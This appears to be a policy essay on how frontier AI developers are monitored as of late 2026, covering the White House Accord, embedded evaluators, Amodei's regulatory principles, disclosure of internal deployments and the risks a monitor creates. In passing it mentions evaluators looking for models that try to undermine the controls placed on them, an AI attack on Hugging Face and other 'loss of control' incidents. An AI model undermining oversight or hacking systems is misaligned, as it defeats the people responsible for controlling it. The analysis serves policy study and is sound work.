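In September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. The companies promise four layers of controls:

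1. Internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

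The first layer includes ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also reproduces. That covers accidents like the one at Hugging Face but would not cover a hack that a company's managers intended.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that each company chooses its own auditor and testing method. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 they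 are to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The board committee could be useful at Developer A, where twenty people now decide what the best model works on. Somebody outside the group would at least receive reports about it. But the Accord doesn't require the committee to tell the government or the public anything, and the committee would probably welcome news that the company was pulling further ahead.

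### Inquiries and lawsuits

An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission can order companies to file special reports for a general study, even if it suspects none of them of wrongdoing. It can also gather evidence for a lawsuit. The study would be monitoring, but gathering evidence could be the first step towards punishment, and the same ambiguity troubled the meat-packers.

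ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state's attorney general called one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit clearly belongs with punishment rather than monitoring, because it accuses the company of wrongdoing. A trial can bring out internal documents that no summary would contain, but only after the damage is done.

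The table compares these instruments as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | What it makes visible | To whom | Power to follow up | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks, summaries of internal risk, incidents | The public for frameworks, state officials for the rest | Fines | Monitoring |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus who the developers are | State officials and the public | Fines | Monitoring |
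| EU AI Act | Model Reports, safety policies, incidents | The AI Office | Demands for documents, tests, required changes, fines | Monitoring and restriction |
| White House Accord | Whether a company's controls work | A committee of its own board | None in law | Voluntary monitoring |
| FTC inquiry | Whatever the commission requests | The commission | Possible lawsuits | Depends on its purpose |
| California's lawsuit | Evidence about incidents | A court, and partly the public | Court orders and penalties | Punishment |

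### Evaluators who work inside the company

None of these laws provides for an embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works within a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons why ordinary testing falls short. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, when the company might already have been using it for months. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring programs cover every copy of the model, and testers can't examine these procedures by sending the model questions.

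Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Exceptions like these can still matter, as the redactions in METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research showed.

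METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Under Anthropic's three-tier system, evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests,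 and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its researchers have, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which staff its assessors talk to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such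 work, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. This seems a fair verdict. The programme's limits matter even more for questions about power than for questions about safety. An evaluator can study a model's behaviour without reading staff messages, but to learn that an executive keeps giving the model odd private tasks, the evaluator may have to hear it from a colleague who noticed.

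Who pays these evaluators is less settled. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR relied on donations and, at least until 2025, took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies gave it free access to their models. But under the White House Accord, the companies are to hire the auditors and will presumably pay them.

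METR reports to the public. Goodfire will also publish, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro. Neither arrangement requires the evaluators to report to a government.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed turning some of these voluntary arrangements into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the industry should slow down enough to proceed safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants legislation to follow:

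1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents. This is monitoring.
2. **Testing and audits.** A government body, or a third party it authorises, would test models and audit developers. Officials could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tests are monitoring, and blocking a model is a restriction.
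3. **Embedded evaluators.** Developers would have to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, which is again monitoring.
4. **A waiting period.** A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and officials could extend the wait. This is a restriction, even if the company spends the time studying the model.
5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** Officials could stop a developer from training or deploying a model that reached a certain capability without matching safeguards. This is also a restriction.

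Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Companies that complied with the new rules would still have to pay for harm they caused through carelessness. This liability compensates victims after a company has been at fault, so it is not monitoring.

How much the waiting period would slow a developer depends on how quickly it builds models. Suppose Developer A takes 120 days to develop each model and starts the next as soon as it finishes the last. Each new model could help for half of its successor's development with a 60-day wait, but only a quarter with a 90-day wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would leave 106 of the 120 days, or 88 per cent. If AI shortened development to 60 days, a 90-day wait would stop a model from helping with its immediate successor. The rule would therefore restrict developers most when AI was speeding up development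 most, which is an advantage. But officials could enforce it only by monitoring when training ended and what the model did afterwards.

Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect. He can't see how lawmakers could define a risk report that companies couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it actually follows. The major companies also test their models already, so requiring tests may change little. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have both given embedded evaluators less than the full access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and the work is expensive and annoying.

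His criticism of the reports is the most persuasive, because a company can follow every heading in a template and still leave out the one fact that matters. The complaint about testing is a little harsh, since Amodei's second principle includes the power to block a model. But that power is only as strong as the definition of "unacceptable risk", which Amodei leaves to future lawmakers.

Others think the proposals are too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The ban would settle who controls such a system by forbidding everyone to build it, but someone would still have to check that nobody was building one in secret.

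### Ninety days in public

Dwarkesh Patel, who wants companies to release their secret internal models, has proposed amending Amodei's waiting period so that a model would have to be public for 90 days before it could help build its successor.

The change would greatly affect Developer A. Under Amodei's version, the company could keep its best model private, wait 90 days and then use it to build the next one, and the public would know no more than before. Under Patel's version, it would have to release the model or stop using it to build the next one. Outsiders could test a released model and Developer B could learn from it, so Developer A's lead would be less likely to keep growing.

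Patel's rule would still restrict companies, and more heavily than Amodei's. It could push a company to release a model that helps people write cyberattacks. Patel considers such a model more dangerous if it is kept in-house, but a company might be able to control a few internal users better than millions of customers. A developer could also release the model in name only by charging $1 million a question. A workable law would have to define "public", perhaps by requiring a normal price and access for independent testers. It might also need an exception for dangerous models, but companies would be tempted to claim that exception for all their best models.

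### A safe model and a growing lead

Suppose Developer A has a perfectly safe model that never escapes, never deceives anyone and refuses to design weapons. Meanwhile, the company's lead over Developer B grows from four months to eight, and the number of people who direct the model falls from twenty to five. Almost none of the current monitoring instruments would reveal either change to outsiders.

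The company's summary for California would truthfully describe a low risk of catastrophe. Its auditor under the Accord would find that the controls worked as intended, because the auditor would judge them by what the five people in charge intended. The EU's officials might ask the right questions, but they would need a reason to look at a model that wasn't on sale.

METR's report on Anthropic is the main exception, since it came close to measuring how an advantage compounds. But METR could do this only because Anthropic gave it access and because the speed of research is also a safety concern. Nobody had a similar reason to count how many people could give the model orders.

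| Proposal | Kind | Would it reveal the growing lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Monitoring | Only if the lead increased the risk |
| Testing and audits, with power to block | Monitoring, then restriction | Partly, through test results |
| Embedded evaluators | Monitoring | Yes, if their terms covered it |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Restriction | Partly, through the dates of new models |
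| Safety standards that rise with capability | Restriction | Partly |
| Patel's 90 days in public | Restriction | Largely, since anyone could test the model |
| Ban on superintelligence | Restriction | No |

None of these proposals is a punishment for being ahead.

Lawmakers have good reasons to focus safety laws on safety. They can agree that nobody wants an AI system to attack a hospital, but they disagree about how much private power is too much. Some information is relevant to both safety and power, since a model that can break into banks is a hazard and also a source of power. But a legislature that wanted to know how much advantage a developer gains from its AI would have to ask about it directly.

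### What an advantage report could contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is a good starting point. It covers any model that does important work on a company's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This prevents a company from avoiding disclosure by selling a few copies of a model and no longer calling it internal.

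They recommend disclosures in four categories. On capabilities, a developer would give test scores, explain how its internal models differ from its public ones, and state what share of the computing it uses internally to run models, rather than train them, goes to each. On usage, it would describe the models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how many of their changes to training systems a human expert reviews. On safety, it would describe its safeguards and how it has tried to defeat them. On governance, it would list forbidden uses and say roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

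Charnock and colleagues warn that news that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could make its rivals race to do the same, and that details of its safeguards could help someone get around them. They suggest publishing only general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. To limit their workload, developers could report test scores every 90 days, or sooner after a major update.

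Most of their list concerns safety, but several items would also show how an advantage was changing. A shorter report could focus on those. Here is an example for Developer A, with invented figures. A "large use" takes more than 1 per cent of the computing power that internal models use in the quarter.

| Item | July to September | October to December |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's computing power used by internal models | 45% | 58% |
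| Internal-external gap, on a fixed set of tests | 8 points | 11 points |
| Share of research tasks that AI completes from general instructions | 30% | 41% |
| People able to give the best model large tasks | 20 | 20 |
| People able to do so without a colleague's approval | 6 | 9 |
| Large uses outside research | None | Protecting a defence ministry's networks |

The figures in the first three rows all rose, as they would if Developer A's lead were compounding, but this doesn't prove that it is, since Developer B's figures may have risen faster. Officials would have both reports and could compare the two companies' best internal models, which no public ranking can do. They could also compare computing power if each company gave its total. Suppose Developer A has the equivalent of 600,000 chips and uses 58 per cent of them for internal models, while Developer B has 800,000 and uses 30 per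 cent. Developer A would then have 348,000 chips working internally and Developer B 240,000, even though Developer A has fewer chips in total.

The lower rows concern control. Nine people can now use the model on their own, up from six, and a ministry has begun to depend on it. Both changes may have innocent explanations, but a regulator would want to ask about them.

### How a company could game the report

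A company has reason to make its lead look smaller to regulators, and sometimes larger to investors, and it can use each item to do so.

A company could easily manipulate the reported share of its computing power used for internal work. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging the share over the month before publication, but a company could do its heavy internal work in the other two months of the quarter. It could also count research as customer service, or rent chips through a subsidiary. Averaging over the whole quarter would prevent the manipulation by timing, and inspectors could catch some of the rest by comparing the company's total computing power with its electricity and cloud bills.

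A company could make its internal-external gap look smaller by testing its best model carelessly, so that it scored badly. It could also leave the model out by calling it an unfinished experiment, or split it into several specialised models that each looked ordinary on a general test. An outside evaluator should therefore run the tests and include any model that does important work, whatever the company calls it.

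The share of research that AI automates depends on what counts as a task. A company could lower the reported share by dividing one human job into ten small tasks, or by having a person click "approve" at every stage and reporting that AI had merely helped. Before a stock-market listing, it might instead inflate the share to impress investors. An evaluator could check the figure by drawing 200 tasks at random and classifying them again. If the true share were 41 per cent, the sample would usually come within about seven percentage points of it, so the check could expose a large false claim but might miss one that was off by only a few points.

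Counting the people allowed to use a model can be misleading. Developer A could give 500 employees permission but let 480 of them run only trivial requests, or let several executives share one account. A better measure would be the smallest number of people whose instructions account for half of the model's computing power. Even this can mislead if assistants enter their bosses' requests, so an evaluator would have to interview staff as well as read the records.

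Uses outside research are the easiest to hide. The company could divide a political campaign into projects that each took 0.9 per cent of its internal computing power. It could describe an attack on a rival's network as a security test. Some harmful uses also need very little computing power, so no threshold based on size would catch them. Evaluators could group projects by client and purpose and read a random sample of small ones, but they would still miss some. A law could impose a heavy fine for a deliberately false entry without penalising the company for its lead.

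## The risks of giving someone the power to monitor

To catch a company that splits up its projects or makes its best model do badly on tests, officials have to read its records and talk to its staff. The more they learn, the more other people will want their files. A minister could use the files to take control of Developer A's model, and a spy could steal them. Developer A might try to influence the officials who keep them. Developer B could learn from the files how far behind it is and cut corners to catch up.

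### When the state wants the model

A government that received Developer A's quarterly reports would know that the company had a model well ahead of anything on sale, and how few people the government would have to pressure to get that model. This matters because, by Forethought contributor nonplus's estimates, most of the risk of extreme concentration involves a head of government. The government could threaten the company's contracts until the company complied, without having to seize anything.

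The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models shows how such pressure works. The company had made its objections public. In March 2026 the government declared it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The label lets officials stop government contractors from using Anthropic's products. In August a California judge found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

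In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The two judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law applied to its conduct, whatever its motives. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed, saying that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't a supply chain risk under the law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably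 will.

The government knew about the restrictions because Anthropic had argued over them in contract talks and in public, and no monitor was involved. A state can therefore pressure a company without a monitor, so only the extra danger that a monitor creates should count against monitoring. But Developer A's managers might write vaguer reports after seeing a court use a company's candour against it.

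The American government also has several uses for what it learns about AI companies. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that in one week in June, President Trump asked developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review before release, ordered the armed forces to adopt advanced AI, and said his team would look into giving the public a stake in AI companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the government already holds shares and calls the purchases "bids for control". An official who reviews a model for safety may therefore work for a government that wants to buy the model or shares in the company that made it.

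Some people want governments to go beyond monitoring and take over AI development or share in it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs can't be trusted with something so dangerous. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman has said that it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, which would eventually "fold in remaining projects". He expects it to be more legitimate and more secure than projects run by large companies or single states.

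Such a project would reduce the number of people in control. If three developers each have twenty people in charge, anyone who wanted to misuse all the best models would have to win over people in three separate companies. After a merger, twenty people in one organisation might be enough. The government would also be monitoring itself. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power. It favours improving whichever arrangement comes about over pushing for one project.

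The best protection is to house the monitor outside any ministry that buys AI or owns shares in AI companies. The law could forbid other agencies to use the monitor's reports in contract decisions, and require the monitor to tell the company and a legislative committee whenever another agency asks for a file. A determined president might ignore all this, as Roosevelt's treatment of the Bureau of Corporations suggests. Officials should therefore never hold a copy of a company's model weights, because only the weights would let a government run the model without the company's help.

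### When the companies shape the monitor

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks the greater danger is that the companies will control the monitor. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to the essay in which Dario Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit it, and that it could revise any that got in its way. He thinks it is a mistake to let an industry design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions are.

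Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much from the company's own backers, they depend on the people they are supposed to check. If they earn a fifth as much for doing the same work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

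Karpf wrote in September, when Amodei was asking mainly for voluntary commitments. In November Amodei proposed that legislation require evaluators and let officials block dangerous models, which answers part of Karpf's complaint. But the leading company still wrote the first draft. A rule requiring evaluators would add little burden for Anthropic, which already has them, while some of its rivals would have to start from nothing. That doesn't make the rule a bad one, but legislators could consider whether they would support it if the ninth-place company had suggested it, and then ask that company what it would change.

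Rules can also protect leading companies by being expensive to follow. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it, but a newcomer with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Belfield would address this by applying the rules only above a threshold of computing power used in training. Only a few very rich companies would be above it, and compliance would be a small part of what they spend on development. He admits that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms let companies reach the frontier with less computing power. Officials would then have to lower the threshold or miss some powerful models, and the leading companies would have a defensible reason to ask for rules that also covered their smaller competitors.

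A compulsory levy would solve much of the pay problem. A hundred examiners at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, which the largest developers could share in proportion to their computing power. Because the levy would be compulsory, no company could punish a critical report by paying less. The law could also bar examiners from joining a company for two years after inspecting it. But $400,000 is far below the eight-figure salaries that Karpf says companies offer their top engineers, so the monitor would still lose some of its best people.

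### When someone steals the files

A monitor that keeps copies of developers' secrets gives thieves another place to look. Suppose that each of five developers has a 4 per cent chance every year of losing its secrets. On average, 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 developers lose them each year. If a monitor copies everything into one office that is just as secure, the office adds another 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. The expected loss doubles, and all five could now lose their secrets in one night. A foreign intelligence service would also try harder to get into that office than into any single company. (The 4 per cent is invented.)

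Governments have lost companies' secrets before. In 2016 hackers got into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that collects hedge funds' Form PF, and obtained companies' results before the public saw them. Traders used the results to make at least $4.1 million. Frontier developers are not very secure either. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

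The files might also endanger people outside the AI industry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI attack could do to it. A monitor who tested whether Developer A's model could shut down a power grid might end up with a list of the grid's weak points.

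Officials can avoid most of these risks by collecting less information, and inspectors can read sensitive records at the company's offices and leave them there. Belfield describes a proposal for monitoring computing power in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve the puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Checks like these can't show who gave the model its instructions, so inspectors would still need to visit.

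### When rivals learn where they stand

Even accurate information can do harm if it reaches competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

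A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams (*n* = 2), with *e* at 1 and µ at 2. The danger depends on what they know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*) = 1. Both teams take full precautions, so the risk is zero.
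- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) = *x*/2, so weak teams gamble more. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3. Its safety therefore averages 2/3, which leaves a risk of one in three.
- **Everybody knows everything.** The team behind would give up all its precautions if that let it win, so the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Averaged over all possible leads, it is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

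In this example, each step towards openness makes the race more dangerous. But the ranking can change when teams care less about losing and can gain more by skimping on safety, as the lower row of the table shows.

| Setting | Nobody knows | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that merging teams usually makes the race safer. But their model covers only accidents, and a merger would leave fewer people in control of whatever the winner built.

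The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If *k* is a country's score, its chance of beating a rival is

P = e^(m*k*₁) / (e^(m*k*₁) + e^(m*k*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A country that is 0.5 ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 95 per cent if m is 6. In this model, public knowledge makes a race more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very decisive. In the plotted example, the two are equally dangerous when m is about 6. Rivals cut more corners when they discover that they are close and fewer when they discover that they are far apart, and the second effect matters more when luck plays a larger part.

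They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented the rush. Yet the Americans learned of their mistake that year and kept building, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles.

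Other research suggests that sharing information can either worsen a race or help prevent one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often, which suggests that telling Developer B it was four months behind could be dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that a confident leader may be keener to race if it knows for certain what it takes to win. But in *The IAEA Solution*, rivals can sometimes avoid a race if the leader shares some of its other discoveries and the follower agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Nobody knows which of these models best describes AI companies, which compete for customers and staff as well as for a single prize.

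The models all concern what competitors know. If Developer A reports to an official in confidence, Developer B knows no more than before, so the models are a reason to be careful about publishing reports, but very little reason to oppose confidential ones. Officials could still reveal something by accident. If inspectors hurried to Developer A's offices a week after the quarterly reports came in, Developer B could guess why. Routine visits to every developer would hide the reason.

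But confidentiality also weakens the case for monitoring, which was that people need information to hold a company to account, because voters can't question figures that only an official has seen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing itself encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also note that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals need to reach any agreement.

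If the monitor publishes only industry-wide figures as a compromise, companies may still be able to work out each other's figures when there are so few of them. Suppose Developer A uses 58 per cent of its computing power for internal models and Developer B uses 30 per cent, and the monitor publishes the average, 44 per cent. Developer B can double the average, subtract its own figure and get 58. The monitor could instead publish a range, such as "between 40 and 50 per cent", or wait six months. If capability doubles every four months, current models would by then be about 2.8 times (2^(6/4)) as capable as those the figure describes. The delay would make the figure less useful to both rivals and voters.

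### Dividing the monitor's power

A single agency that received every report could notice that a company's computing power was growing while fewer people controlled it. But an ambitious president, a lobbyist or a spy would need to gain influence or access at only one office.

A government could split the reports among several bodies so that none of them could hand over the full picture. A testing institute might receive the results for each company's best model, while a company regulator learns how many people can direct that model. But the two bodies might miss something a single agency would have spotted, unless each had to alert the other to large changes.

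A legislature's auditor could oversee the monitor instead of the companies. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office already audits federal agencies for Congress. Such an auditor could check who had opened Developer A's file and why. It has no military or investments that could benefit from the information, but it usually discovers misuse only after it happens, and it has less influence when the president's party controls the legislature.

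| Design | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | Connects different kinds of evidence | One office to misuse, capture or rob |
| Several bodies with partial views | Limits what any official can hand over | May miss the pattern |
| Legislature's auditor | Exposes misuse by the monitor | Often acts late |
| Published totals, confidential detail | Gives voters something to discuss | Rivals may work out the detail |

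The choice matters because even a small chance of misuse can outweigh the benefit of monitoring. In the earlier cost-benefit example, monitoring had a net benefit of 4 units before side effects. Suppose a government's misuse of the reports would cause 300 units of harm. If monitoring adds a 1 per cent chance of this, the expected harm is 0.01 × 300 = 3 units, and monitoring still comes out 1 unit ahead. At 2 per cent, the expected harm is 6 units, and society would be better off without monitoring. The break-even chance is 4/300, or about 1.3 per cent. All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of misuse precisely enough to tell 1 per cent from 2.

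It therefore makes sense to choose a design that makes misuse less likely. Suppose an agency has a 2 per cent chance of giving in to an improper demand, but misuse requires files from two such agencies. If their decisions were independent, the chance that both gave in would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. The real chance would be higher, because the same president could pressure both. If the second gave in half of the times that the first did, the chance would be 1 per cent, which is low enough for the benefits of monitoring to outweigh its risks.

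The split could also make monitoring less effective. If monitoring averted 20 per cent of the original harm instead of 25, the benefit would fall from 5 units to 4. Subtracting 1 unit for direct costs and 3 for misuse would leave nothing to offset theft, capture or racing. That is still better than the single agency's loss of 2 units, but no better than having no monitor. Collecting less sensitive information looks like the better first step, because it makes the files less useful to both a government and a thief.

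### Is information useless without power?

Some critics worry instead that a monitor this restrained would achieve nothing. Karpf points out that bank supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it, and that large fines back them up. He thinks this sort of monitoring fails without such enforcement. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

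When monitoring is voluntary, a company can send its examiners home, and it will be tempted to do so if they find something embarrassing. The solution is to make access compulsory and fine companies that refuse or lie, which doesn't require giving the examiners control of the model.

Information can also change behaviour when the person who collects it has no power to punish. American railways corrected most of Standard Oil's secret rates before any court ordered them to, and injuries fell at mines whose owners had to report their safety records to investors. But prosecutors could act on the facts in the first case, and investors could in the second. Developer A's best model has no customers to lose, so publicity alone would probably have less effect on the developer.

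The monitor therefore needs to report to a body that can act on its findings and must respond to them. Suppose it finds that the number of people who direct Developer A's best model has fallen from twenty to five. The law could give a separate regulator 30 days to seek a restriction, ask the company for more evidence, or explain in writing why it will do neither. If capability doubles every four months, the model would improve by about 19 per cent in that time (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), which is acceptable if it allows a considered decision. If the regulator misses the deadline, the legislature's auditor could report this, and legislators could ask about the missed deadline in public without revealing the company's figures.
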